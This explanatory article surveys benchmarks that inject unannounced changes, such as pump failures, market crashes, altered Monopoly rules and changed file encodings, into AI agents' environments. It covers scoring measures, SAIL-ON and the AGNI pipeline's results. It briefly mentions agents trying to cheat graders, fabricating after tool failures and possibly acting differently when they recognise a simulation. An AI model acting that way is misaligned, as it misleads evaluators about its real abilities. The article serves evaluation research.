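# Testing AI agents on unseen events: benchmarks that simulate equipment failures, market shocks and other novel edge cases

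## What these benchmarks test and how they are built

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running commands on a computer, calling software tools, placing orders or adjusting a machine's controls. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare agents. Some benchmarks add a disturbance, or unannounced change to the agent's surroundings, such as a pump failure, a fire at a supplier's factory, a price collapse or a folder becoming read-only. The agent's task stays the same, and the score measures how much of it the agent still completes.

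Most benchmarks don't include unexpected events such as equipment failures or market shocks. Developers train a system on one set of tasks and test it on similar ones, so a high score is good evidence of how it will perform on more tasks of that kind but weak evidence of how it will perform on anything else. In *Open-world Machine Learning*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) trace this practice to an assumption in most machine-learning research that neither the environment nor the model will change after release. Keeping the test tasks secret helps less than one might expect. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out that training tasks may closely resemble the secret ones, since a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on.

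An agent's score on ordinary tasks can be a misleading guide to how well it handles unexpected changes. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 140 computer tasks in two versions, one ordinary and one with a change the agent wasn't told about. GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the ordinary tasks and Kimi-2.6 solved 92.7%, but on the changed versions they solved 61.9% and 74.7%. Anyone choosing between the two by their ordinary scores would have picked the one that coped worse with the changes. The ordinary score still gives some information, because the three weakest models on the ordinary tasks were also the three weakest on the changed ones.

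### Rare, shifted and new

Events can fall outside a system's training in different ways, as examples from driving show. Fog so thick that a driver cannot see the end of the bonnet is an edge case, a rare situation at or beyond the limits the designers had in mind. The road and its rules are unchanged. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition among researchers on automated vehicles, but "rare" is relative in the definitions it reviews. A single car may never meet the situation, while a full fleet will meet it often enough for it to be a problem. Some researchers reserve the term "corner case" for a combination of ordinary conditions, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking.

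Suppose a driver moves from a dry city to one where it rains most days. No single wet day is unusual, but rain is now more common, which a statistician would call a shift in the distribution of the data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) starts from a similar gap between the scenes developers have collected and all the scenes that can occur on the road.

Suppose the council reverses a one-way street overnight. The driver's old habit is now dangerous, and more past trips would only strengthen it. This is a structural novelty, a change that makes an assumption held by the agent or its builders false. A broken machine is also a structural novelty if the agent's plan relied on it. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) lists changes to the distribution of values separately from changes that add or remove a whole process or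 alter the rules, as when officials change the rules of a race. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives chess examples, including a game in which a player who captures a piece also loses one. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues) calls such changes "structurally unexpected".

Novelty is different from rarity. Electric scooters were new to automated cars when they first appeared, and could cause trouble even where they were common. Fog is rare in some places, but it isn't a new phenomenon. The two problems also need different remedies. For rare conditions, developers can collect more foggy or rainy scenes and retrain. According to Holder and colleagues, after a structural novelty the agent itself has to notice that something is wrong and adapt quickly, with very little experience.

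### The parts of a benchmark

The environment is the world in which the agent acts. Singh and colleagues use an ordinary computer with files and programs. Often the environment is a simulator, a program that computes how a plant, market or business responds to what the agent does. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a chemical plant that turns isopropyl alcohol into acetone. The plant has 22 alarms and five pairs of pumps, with one pump in each pair running and the other on standby. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in a single asset, where traders' orders queue by price and time of arrival. Langley argues that simulators are practical because real settings offer few opportunities to introduce novelty, whereas a simulator can read the change from a configuration file.

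The normal task comes next. In the chemical plant, it is to keep about four tonnes of acetone flowing per hour. The agent should be able to do this when nothing unusual happens; otherwise, its failure during an unexpected event can't be attributed to that event. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), which tests agents on software tools that break, stores each task as a record with an instruction, a description of the tools, a starting state, criteria for success, a plan of the faults to come, and limits on steps, calls and retries. Singh and colleagues use only three items: an instruction *I*, an environment *E* and a grader *G*. The base task is (*I*, *E*, *G*) and the novel task is (*I*, *E′*, *G*). Only the environment differs, so a drop in the score must come from that change or from chance.

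Injection means putting a chosen change or failure into the environment at a chosen moment. In the supply-chain game of *MANGO Arena* (2026), a fire in period 5 destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production until the end of period 7. In CrashGym, an outside account sells 160 to 240 lots at step 8 of 96. Langley prefers random timing, so that agents cannot anticipate the event. Vyas and Mercangöz always start the first fault ten minutes into a run, which makes runs easy to compare but would let an agent that has experience with the benchmark learn when to expect the fault.

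A useful event also has to require a response from the agent, and some response has to work. Singh and colleagues keep a change only if the original solution now fails and a revised one succeeds. The chemical plant benchmark has no such filter, and six of its 20 fault scenarios do little to distinguish good agents from poor ones. In two of them, the plant keeps running without intervention. In the other four, which all involve a loss of cooling to the condenser, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that would save the plant.

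What the agent is told can change what a benchmark tests. *SkillChain-Gym* (2026), a simulated factory, includes a shock in which a new product requires a skill that none of the workers has. The announced variant tests planning, because the product appears in the forecast beforehand and a sensible agent starts training workers. In the surprise variant, the forecast omits the product until the day it arrives, so the agent has to react quickly. Singh and colleagues ran a version of their tasks in which the instruction stated the change but gave no advice about it, and the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover and work out the change during the task. In the chemical plant, the agent receives a ranked list of likely faults drawn from a catalogue, so it never has to identify a failure missing from that catalogue.

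The damage a benchmark detects depends on what it measures. In MANGO Arena, a simple scripted player that orders exactly what its customers order from it served 100% of final demand both with and without the fire. But with the fire, the swings in the supplier's own orders relative to those in customer demand rose from 0.7 to 6.6. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests a case in which a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost. An agent that tries again charges the customer twice, and a grader that checks only the final answer may pass it, so the benchmark's graders count what reached the outside service. Agents following a plain retry rule produced duplicates in 53.3% of trials.

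The last component is a comparison run of the same task without the event. Its simplest use is to calculate the adaptation gap, the success rate on base tasks minus the success rate on the matching novel tasks. Across the seven models Singh and colleagues tested, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, a gap of 30.7 percentage points. Sah and colleagues pair each run that has a fault with a fault-free run that starts from the same seed, the number that fixes the random draws. They calculate the agent's recovery rate only from pairs in which the fault-free run succeeded. Agents completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs and recovered in 46.7% of the eligible pairs. The main study used two small language models, so these rates are weak evidence of how the strongest agents would perform, though Sah and colleagues saw the same separation between completion and recovery in commercial models.

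One fault-free run is seldom enough to measure a fault's effect. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) scores each model against its own fault-free runs, so that a model is not penalized for tasks it could never finish. But two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time. If runs with a fault matched their fault-free references 60% of the time, the fault would have lowered agreement by only 3.3 percentage points.

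### A worked example

Take an invented warehouse. On a normal day an agent fills 95 of 100 orders. A conveyor fails, and the same agent fills 70. A second comparison run shows what happens if the agent carries on as though the conveyor still worked: it fills 50. The failure put 95 − 50 = 45 orders at risk, and the agent's response saved 70 − 50 = 20 of them. As a formula,

recovered share = (score after the event − score with no response) / (normal score − score with no response)

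which here is (70 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 20/45, or 44%.

The raw score of 70 is compatible with very different agents, as two more invented warehouses show.

| Invented case | Normal day | After the failure | No response | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse above | 95 | 70 | 50 | 44% |
| A weaker agent that copes well | 72 | 70 | 50 | 91% |
| A conveyor that hardly mattered | 95 | 70 | 68 | 7% |

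All three agents score 70. The weaker agent is mediocre on a normal day and loses almost nothing when the conveyor stops. The agent in the bottom row did next to nothing useful, since the warehouse would have filled 68 orders without any response. The adaptation gap separates the weaker agent, at 2 points, from the other two, but it is 25 for both of them. Only the run with no response shows the difference between those two. Holder and colleagues describe a similar baseline, an agent that learned the normal task and has no means of adapting.

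In the published results for the chemical plant, summed over the 20 scenarios, the plant earned $34,202 without faults and lost $364,878 with faults and no agent, a difference of $399,080. With three of the four language models tested, agents whose proposed actions had to pass a check before being carried out recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of that difference, or 52% to 66%. About 90% of the difference comes from a fixed $20,000 charge for each of 18 plant stops, so the percentages mostly reflect how many stops the agents avoided. They are also based on only one run of each combination of model, check and scenario.

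Vyas and Mercangöz add that the fault-free score is a point of comparison, not an upper bound. In the warehouse example, calling all 45 orders "avoidable" losses assumes that some response could have brought the warehouse back to 95. If the best possible rerouting fills only 80, the agent saved 20 of the 30 orders that any response could have saved, or 67%. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the agent only two possible interventions and simulating both. They score the agent by its regret, the difference between the result of its choice and the result of the better one. A warehouse manager has thousands of options, too many to simulate them all.

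### Two meanings of "open world"

Researchers use "open world" in two different senses. In the older sense, used by Langley and Holder and colleagues, an open world can change suddenly and without warning, and open-world learning studies agents that must detect the change and adapt to it. Much of this work used games and simulators under *SAIL-ON*, a completed DARPA research programme on novelty. Usage varies even within this older sense. In *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, Xu separates partially open worlds from fully open ones and warns that the partial kind can draw attention towards skills for one particular problem. A simulator with a fixed menu of injected failures seems only partially open.

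Kapoor and colleagues use "open-world" differently, for evaluations built on long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers study closely in a few runs, such as managing a small office shop with real customers and money. Some are field trials, in which the agent acts on real customers, money, equipment or services. Many of the others they survey are large software projects, such as building a compiler from scratch, and some run inside a sandbox, as when a language model plays Pokémon. Researchers don't need to inject surprises into the shop, because they occur naturally. But researchers can't replay the same week without, say, an awkward customer, so they have no comparison run from which to calculate a recovered share.

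### Four approaches and their disagreements

Evaluators build these benchmarks in four main ways. Some hide the injected event from both the agent and its developers. Others find an assumption that a successful run depended on, then make it false. Much recent work goes into detailed simulators, in which the effects of a failed pump spread through a plant, or those of a forced sale through a market. Some companies and researchers instead have the agent run a real business. Evaluators disagree mainly about what makes an injected event both new and believable, whether simulator scores predict how an agent will behave in deployment, and whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a simulation.

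## The case for changes hidden from the agent's builders

A developer who knows that a test will add a third die to a board game can write code for three dice. The agent will then pass mainly because its developer prepared well, so the result is poor evidence of how it would handle a change its developer hadn't prepared for. Researchers in open-world learning therefore want one team to write the changes and another team, which hasn't seen them, to build the agents.

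In Cohen's *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Mayank Kejriwal, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, says that developers fit their systems to a familiar benchmark "whether you know it or not". He would base AI testing on clinical trials, where blind evaluation is standard. A "red team" would write and run the tests, and a "blue team" would build the AI without knowing what the tests contain.

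DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, made the same complaint in its 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*. One fault it lists in existing research is that the people developing a solution also created the novelty that tested it. Holder and colleagues add that such experiments misrepresent what an agent can do in an open world and often lead to over-engineered systems that fail in deployment. They don't report testing the same agent on both changes written by its builders and changes written by strangers, so the size of the bias is unclear.

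### Three forms of open-world learning

Kejriwal and colleagues divide open-world learning into weak, semi-strong and strong forms. In Cohen's example, a self-driving car whose training included no walking birds meets a chicken on a city street. A weak system detects that something unexpected has happened. A semi-strong system can also characterise it, for instance as a small animal that may run in either direction. A strong system adapts in real time by braking or steering around the bird.

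Kejriwal and colleagues want a fully developed system to be "antifragile" as well as robust. Such a system would withstand a bad event and also become better at handling such events, as an immune system does after an infection.

### The SAIL-ON programme

SAIL-ON ran from 2019 to 2023. DARPA planned it around three groups: one to build novelty generators, which are programs that alter a game or some other test domain, one to build the agents, and a government team to check the agents independently and prepare a final military test. Holder and colleagues count six evaluation teams and ten agent teams, separated by what they call a firewall. DARPA also required each agent to work in several domains, which made it harder for a team to win by tuning its agent to one game. The domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom, and CartPole, in which the agent balances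 a pole on a moving cart. Some teams worked on recognising images or human activities instead.

The firewall hid the particular changes, but the agent builders knew what kinds of change to expect. DARPA's plan had both groups maintain a shared classification of novelty, which they revised several times. The final version has eight levels. The chess examples below come from Holder and colleagues, and the Angry Birds examples from *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), which describes one evaluation team's testbed. In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs.

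| Level | Chess example | Angry Birds example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | The board has more columns | A pig or block has a new colour |
| 2. Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | A fan blows objects sideways |
| 3. Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | An existing updraught becomes stronger |
| 4. Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | The slingshot moves to the other side |
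| 5. Interactions | Capturing a piece costs the player one too | Round wooden blocks become magnetic |
| 6. Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | Gravity turns upside down |
| 7. Goals | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type | The updraught now pushes objects down |
| 8. Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | A storm starts once the first bird is gone |

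According to Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, the programme introduced novel objects (level 1) in its first phase, the next four levels in the second and the last three in the third. They warn that a higher level is not necessarily harder for an agent. A slower opponent (level 3) may not affect a chess program, while extra columns (level 1) could make its knowledge of openings useless. DARPA had hoped for measures of novelty that would correspond to difficulty. After the programme ended, Holder and colleagues concluded that there was still no clear way to predict how hard a task would be, partly because difficulty depends on the agent. Formal theories of novelty, such as the one Terrance Boult and colleagues proposed, address the more basic question of what counts as novel.

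### Changing the rules of Monopoly

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, the simulator used in SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests. In ordinary Monopoly, players roll two dice to move around a 40-space board, buy properties and charge rent to anyone who lands on them. A player who owns every property of one colour has a monopoly and may build houses and hotels there, which raise the rent steeply. Players earn $200 for each lap of the board. The last player who isn't bankrupt wins.

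Visitors to the NeurIPS conference in 2020 could try GNOME by picking four computer players and a change to the game, then watching the altered game play out. The simplest player never traded or built, and declared bankruptcy when it ran out of cash. Two others followed increasingly sophisticated hand-written rules, and the fourth had learned some of its decisions by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. None of the four could adapt during play, so the demonstration showed what happens to fixed strategies when the game changes.

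One option raised the number of dice from two to three, four or five, which changes what is worth buying. The two most expensive properties, Park Place and Boardwalk, are the same colour and two spaces apart. With two dice, a player who has paid rent on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk with the next throw. With three dice the lowest throw is three, so the chance is zero. Properties of one colour are generally close together, and Kejriwal and Thomas conclude that a monopoly brings in less revenue than before.

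The railroads remain a good source of income. They are ten spaces apart, and a throw of exactly ten comes up 12.5% of the time with three dice (27 of 216 combinations), against 8.3% with two (3 of 36). Players also get around the board in about four throws instead of six, so they collect $200 more often. An agent that understands why monopolies are profitable can work this out and bid more for railroads, whereas one that has only learned that monopolies win games will keep overpaying for monopolies.

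The effect of a new colour in Monopoly depends on which properties get it. If Boardwalk alone turns from blue to lime green, it becomes the only property of its colour, and whoever buys it can build on it at once. The same is true of Park Place, which is now the only blue property. Before the change, a player had to own both to build on either. But if both turn lime green, the strategy stays the same, and an agent that can't adapt can play on without trouble as long as the unfamiliar colour doesn't crash it.

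A more drastic version turns every coloured property green except Boardwalk and Park Place. Players have little hope of completing such a large green set, so the blue pair and the railroads are the realistic ways to win. When two of the demonstration's players each owned one of the blue properties, each usually tried to trade for the other's, and neither would sell. The $200 they collected each lap kept them solvent, and the game tended never to end.

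GNOME can also stretch a space over several positions. If each of the two tax spaces covers five positions, players will pay the tax more often and should hold more cash. If a property covers five positions, a smart player should buy it even at a steep premium.

### The trial and its scores

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes evaluation trials in which an agent plays 100 games against three fixed opponents. Each trial starts with the normal rules. The evaluators then introduce one change, at a point the agent's builders don't know, and keep it for the rest of the trial. The agent can't go offline to retrain, and it must signal when it is confident that something has changed. Dice and cards add a lot of luck, so the evaluators run several trials for each change. Some changes vary from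 game to game. For example, the simulator might draw a new number of dice, from three to five, at the start of each game.

Two measures cover detection. The first is the share of trials with a correct detection:

share detected = (trials in which the agent's first alarm comes after the change) / (all trials)

A single alarm before the change spoils the trial, which stops an agent from scoring well by sounding the alarm constantly. The second measure is the average delay:

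average delay = (total games from the change to the first alarm, over correctly detected trials) / (number of correctly detected trials)

Detection delay leaves out trials in which the agent missed the change or gave a false alarm, so it means little without the share of correct detections. Gamage and colleagues tested a simple agent called Pig Shooter, which shoots only at pigs. Of the agents whose detection they measured, it had the shortest delay but also the lowest share of correct detections.

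The remaining measures cover performance after the change, which SAIL-ON compared with that of the non-adapting baseline agent:

reaction performance = (agent's performance after the change) / (baseline's performance before the change)

relative performance = (agent's performance after the change) / (agent's performance after the change + baseline's performance after the change)

Suppose the baseline wins 40% of games before a change and 20% after it, and the agent wins 30% after it. The agent's reaction performance is 30/40 = 0.75, so it has not reached the baseline's old level. Its relative performance is 30/(30 + 20) = 0.6, where 0.5 would mean that the agent only matched the baseline. Evaluators also calculated both measures for the first tenth of the altered games, to see how an agent coped at first. They calculated relative performance for the last tenth, to see how well it performed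 by the end.

A weakness of reaction performance is that it mixes adaptation with ordinary skill. An agent that wins 80% of games before the change and 60% after it still scores 60/40 = 1.5 against the same baseline. The adaptation gap would show the loss of 20 percentage points. These trials also cannot test for antifragility in the full sense. Each trial contains one change, and in NovPhy the agent returns to its starting state before the next trial, so it has no chance to get better at handling changes in general.

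### The 2021 Monopoly results

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built the agent that did best on most measures in an independent SAIL-ON evaluation. The agent played one game using a hand-written formula and contained no language model, so its scores are almost no evidence of how well current agents adapt, but they are still useful for understanding the measures.

The evaluators sorted the changes into three classes. Attribute changes alter a value, such as a rent. Class changes add a new kind of object or action. Representation changes alter how the board is laid out, for example by moving properties. The evaluators also graded each change as easy, medium or hard.

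| Change | Share detected | Games won | Best competitor's games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Class, easy | 40.0% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 46.7% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48.0% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52.0% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
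| Representation, medium | 32.0% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32.0% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

Across the nine kinds of change, how often the agent detected a change was only weakly correlated with how often it won (about 0.17). The agent detected hard representation changes in 32% of trials and still won 82% of its games, slightly more than under the normal rules. It detected hard class changes more often, in 48% of trials, but won only 29% of its games, compared with 43% for the best competitor.

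The agent's design suggests why. It looks one move ahead and gives each resulting position a value:

value = assets + short-term rent + long-term rent + monopoly potential

The agent reads the inputs to this formula, such as rents and colour groups, from the current state of the game where it can. To calculate monopoly potential, for example, it estimates the rent it could earn from a full colour set and halves that estimate for each property it still lacks. In the normal game, an agent that owns Boardwalk but not Park Place halves the estimate. If Boardwalk becomes the only property of its colour, the agent counts the full amount, so it would play differently without having to conclude that the rules had changed.

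Moving properties around the board does even less damage. The long-term rent term treats every property as equally likely to be landed on, so the order doesn't affect it. A new kind of building could do more damage, because the formula may have no term for it. The agent could detect the change but be unable to estimate the building's value. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since the evaluators hid the details of the changes and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not trace the losses to a cause.

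Holder and colleagues likewise found, across the programme as a whole, that how well an agent reacted did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the novelty. Some agents coped because their method never relied on what had changed. Being able to characterise a novelty did not help agents adapt much either. The three forms of open-world learning are therefore a poor guide to the order in which an agent acquires its abilities. The Monopoly agent, for example, often managed the "strong" task of adapting without first managing the "weak" one. Detection may still be valuable, because an agent that copes without noticing the change can't warn the people who rely on it.

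Noticing a change was more closely linked to performance in human players. Gamage and colleagues combined eight novelties with five physical tasks, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig, and had 47 people play the 40 combinations. There was only one combination in which players did equally well whether or not they had noticed the change. Its novelty was a stronger updraught, which called for a slightly different aim. In several others, players who took longer to notice the change did worse.

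People also did far better than the agents. They correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually on the first altered task, while the best agent managed about 45%. This comparison somewhat favors people, because the experimenters asked them after every task whether they had noticed anything new. But the gap in adaptation was sometimes just as large. When the slingshot moved to the other side of the screen, people solved 97% of the last two tasks and all 11 agents solved none. The learning agents aimed with a supplied trajectory planner, and none of them could adjust it for shots in the other direction. Their developers probably hadn't realized they were making an assumption about the slingshot's position.

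### The costs of secrecy

Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the test from the agent's builders makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results, but they consider the separation essential. The builders also learn less from a hidden test, as the unexplained losses to hard class changes show.

Keeping changes hidden also gets harder over time. The Monopoly evaluators drew on a library of about 45 to 50 changes and periodically released a few to help the agent teams improve, which left fewer that the teams hadn't seen. DARPA had preferred generators that produce unpredictable changes to ones that pick from a long list, but a library of 50 is closer to a list. Writing new changes by hand is slow, and later benchmarks for language-model agents automate part of it.

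A firewall also cannot stop builders from guessing. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had no list of the coming changes, yet they wrote code to detect added or missing dice, dice with extra sides and loaded dice. They had good reason to expect changes to the dice, since Kejriwal and Thomas used dice as a public example. If the agent handled such a change well, that would be partly because its builders guessed well. Kejriwal and Thomas also rely on "good faith". An agent could spot a change from an irrelevant trace in the software, such as an unfamiliar label, and the evaluators expected teams not to exploit this.

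### Whether games are too simple

In a simple game such as Monopoly, an evaluator can change one rule, hold everything else fixed and repeat the trial until luck averages out. Defenders of such tests can give this as their answer to the obvious objection that a Monopoly board is nothing like a power station or a battlefield. Many games also already have good players, which provide a baseline. DARPA explicitly required such a baseline by having each evaluation team choose a domain that an existing AI system could already handle.

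This reply works better for failures than for successes. Builders learn something worrying if their agent can't cope when a slingshot moves across the screen, but they learn much less if it copes, because the real world also contains noise that a tidy game leaves out. In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difficulty with an underwater robot whose planning system came from a simple simulator. In open water, such a system will tend to report endless mismatches between its sensors and its model of the world, and can get stuck replanning while the robot drifts off course. Developers had to simplify the sensor data before the robot could do any useful task. Almost every moment looks like a novelty to a robot like that, so a low rate of false alarms at Monopoly would be weak evidence of a low rate at sea.

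SAIL-ON's researchers also applied the method to military simulation. Chadwick and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI agent sends a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition store near two missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles keep their usual range. When the range increases, the agent doesn't recognise the change and keeps sending aircraft, which the missiles destroy.

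The same eight levels apply. A launcher might become mobile or turn out to be a decoy (actions). A broken sensor might send nothing (relations), or a compromised one might send false data (interactions). The launchers might stop defending the store and start hunting the jet (goals). Each trial is again a series of simulated battles with a change introduced partway through. Chadwick and colleagues initially set the missile range at 50, 55 or 60 kilometres for the easy, medium and hard versions. They planned to draw it later from a bell curve around each value, to make the test less regular.

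Destroying the target without losses earns 1 point, aborting the mission earns 0.5, and failing earns 0. Unlike in Monopoly, an agent that recognises an unfamiliar danger and turns back therefore gets some credit, which seems right for any setting where a failed attempt does serious damage.

It is debatable how far this answers the objection. The missile scenario has more realistic content than Angry Birds, but it is still small, and Chadwick and colleagues concede that it offers few meaningful examples of the three highest levels. They also describe how the test works but don't report agents' scores on it. Their work shows that the method can be applied to a more serious domain, but not whether an agent that adapts to altered board games will also adapt there.

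### How the programme ended

SAIL-ON held three major evaluations, each with more domains and more types of novelty than the last. By the end, agents had to handle all eight levels of novelty in three domains as well as the military one, and to describe each novelty using the shared classification.

Holder and colleagues offer general lessons from the programme rather than a full review of its results. They are not neutral, because they include Ted Senator, whom the 2019 call names as programme manager, and Bryan Loyall, who helped build one of the agents. But their lessons are fairly candid, and several, such as the limited value of characterising a novelty, go against what the programme set out to show.

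Keeping the teams separate has not become normal practice. Kejriwal told Cohen that such testing was neither widespread nor strict enough, and he wants conferences, reviewers and funding agencies such as the US National Science Foundation to require it. He would also require grant applicants to have a plan for making their studies more robust.

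## The case for changes aimed at the agent's assumptions

Suppose an evaluator makes a folder read-only to see how an agent copes. If the agent had already planned to save its files elsewhere, it passes without adapting. Deleting the only copy of the input data, on the other hand, would stop any agent. Neither result is evidence about how well the agent adapts. Supporters of targeted changes therefore start from a successful run, work out what the agent assumed, and change the environment so that the assumption no longer holds.

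A change can have no effect on a test even when evaluators choose it with some care. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tied each fault to a particular tool call that they expected the agent to make. In 118 of their 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agent never made that call. One type of fault, which cut short the data a tool returned, fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the tool had only one row to return. The published totals include all these runs, so the agent probably faced no actual fault in some of the apparent recoveries.

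Whether a change matters also depends on the agent. Moving properties around the Monopoly board did little harm to the SAIL-ON agent, but it could ruin an agent that had learned which parts of the board pay best.

### Chaos engineering

For years, software engineers have deliberately caused failures in running systems, a practice called chaos engineering. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) cites ChaosMonkey, a Netflix program that shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts new ones by itself. In *Chaos Engineering* (2017), Netflix engineers set out four principles: state a hypothesis about the system's normal behaviour, vary real-world events, experiment on the live system, and automate the experiments to run continuously. They test their hypotheses against measures of what users receive, and use readings from inside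 the system only as a supplement.

Random shutdowns make sense when a system has many interchangeable servers and should survive the loss of any of them. An agent working through one task has far fewer interchangeable parts, so a random failure is more likely to be either harmless or fatal. Lineage-driven fault injection is more selective. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that it targets the dependencies whose loss is most likely to spoil the outcome. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied chaos engineering to language-model agents and describes itself as the first systematic attempt to do so. Singh and colleagues use something closer to the selective method, but on isolated copies of a computer rather than a live system.

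### How AGNI builds a test

Singh and colleagues published their pipeline, Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection (AGNI), in September 2026. GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, fills every role in the pipeline, with a separate prompt for each. In one of their base tasks, the agent must count the lines containing the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO in some log files. The pipeline handles a task like this in six steps.

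1. **Sample runs.** GPT-5.5 attempts the base task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. **Extract assumptions.** GPT-5.5 reads the task, the grader, a reference solution and all eight runs, including any failures. It lists what the solutions relied on that the instruction never promised. In the log task, they relied on an ordinary text search being able to find the words.
3. **Propose changes.** For each relevant category, the model writes five proposals. The categories are what the agent can observe, how it can act, what it may do, and how the environment responds. AGNI discards near-duplicates, changes that look too hard to build and changes that look too mild. The proposal for the log task was to store the same text in a different encoding, UTF-16, which puts an extra zero byte between the letters so that the usual search finds nothing.
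4. **Build the change.** The model edits the environment and writes an adapted solution. It gets one chance to repair a failed build.
5. **Run the solutions.** The adapted solution must pass and the old reference solution must fail. GPT-5.5 then makes eight fresh attempts without being told of the change, and at least one must pass.
6. **Read the new runs.** Every passing run must show that the agent adapted to the change. A single attempt to cheat the grader, even in a run that failed, is enough for AGNI to reject the task.

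AGNI differs from a test that breaks things at random because the old solution fails in step 5. But the assumptions came from GPT-5.5's runs, and another model might solve the task differently. Singh and colleagues therefore checked how often each of seven models used a tool, file or path that the change affected. The models did so in 90.7% to 99.0% of runs, depending on the model and task set. At most 2.7% of successful runs avoided the changed part altogether. A model can use a changed tool without relying on the assumption, but few of the changes can have been entirely irrelevant to the models' solutions.

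### Measuring what disclosure recovers

Besides the adaptation gap, Singh and colleagues calculate two measures from the version of each task whose instruction states the change:

disclosure gain = (success rate when told of the change) − (success rate when not told)

recovery fraction = (disclosure gain) / (adaptation gap)

A hypothetical agent solves 90% of base tasks, 60% of novel tasks, and 81% of novel tasks when the instruction describes the change. Its adaptation gap is 90 − 60 = 30 points and its disclosure gain is 81 − 60 = 21 points, so its recovery fraction is 21/30, or 0.7. The agent lost 21 of the 30 points because it had to discover the change for itself. It lost the other nine because the novel tasks are harder even when it knows what has changed.

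The recovery fraction is unreliable when the gap is small. If an agent's gap is two points and disclosure raises its score by one, its recovery fraction is 50%, but a one-point gain could easily be chance. This does not affect the published figures, because Singh and colleagues calculated the fraction on a set where every model's gap was at least 15 points. The fraction ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% across the models.

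### Results for seven models

The tests use 140 pairs of command-line tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model attempted each version of a task five times. The table gives success rates in per cent, before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
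| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets. The smallest gap was GPT-5.5's 9.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2, and the largest was GPT-OSS-120B's 49.2 points on Endless Terminals.

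The gap can mislead when base scores differ. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds of its successes and Kimi-2.6 lost a sixth, but their gaps of 14.3 and 12.4 points make them look about equally adaptable. Mistral-Large-3 solved only 21% of the base tasks, so its gap could not have exceeded 21 points.

Letting a model reason for longer usually helped. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed Endless Terminals tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.9% at its highest, and its gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on the changed tasks at the medium setting and scored about four points lower at the high setting.

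### Whether ordinary skill predicts adaptation

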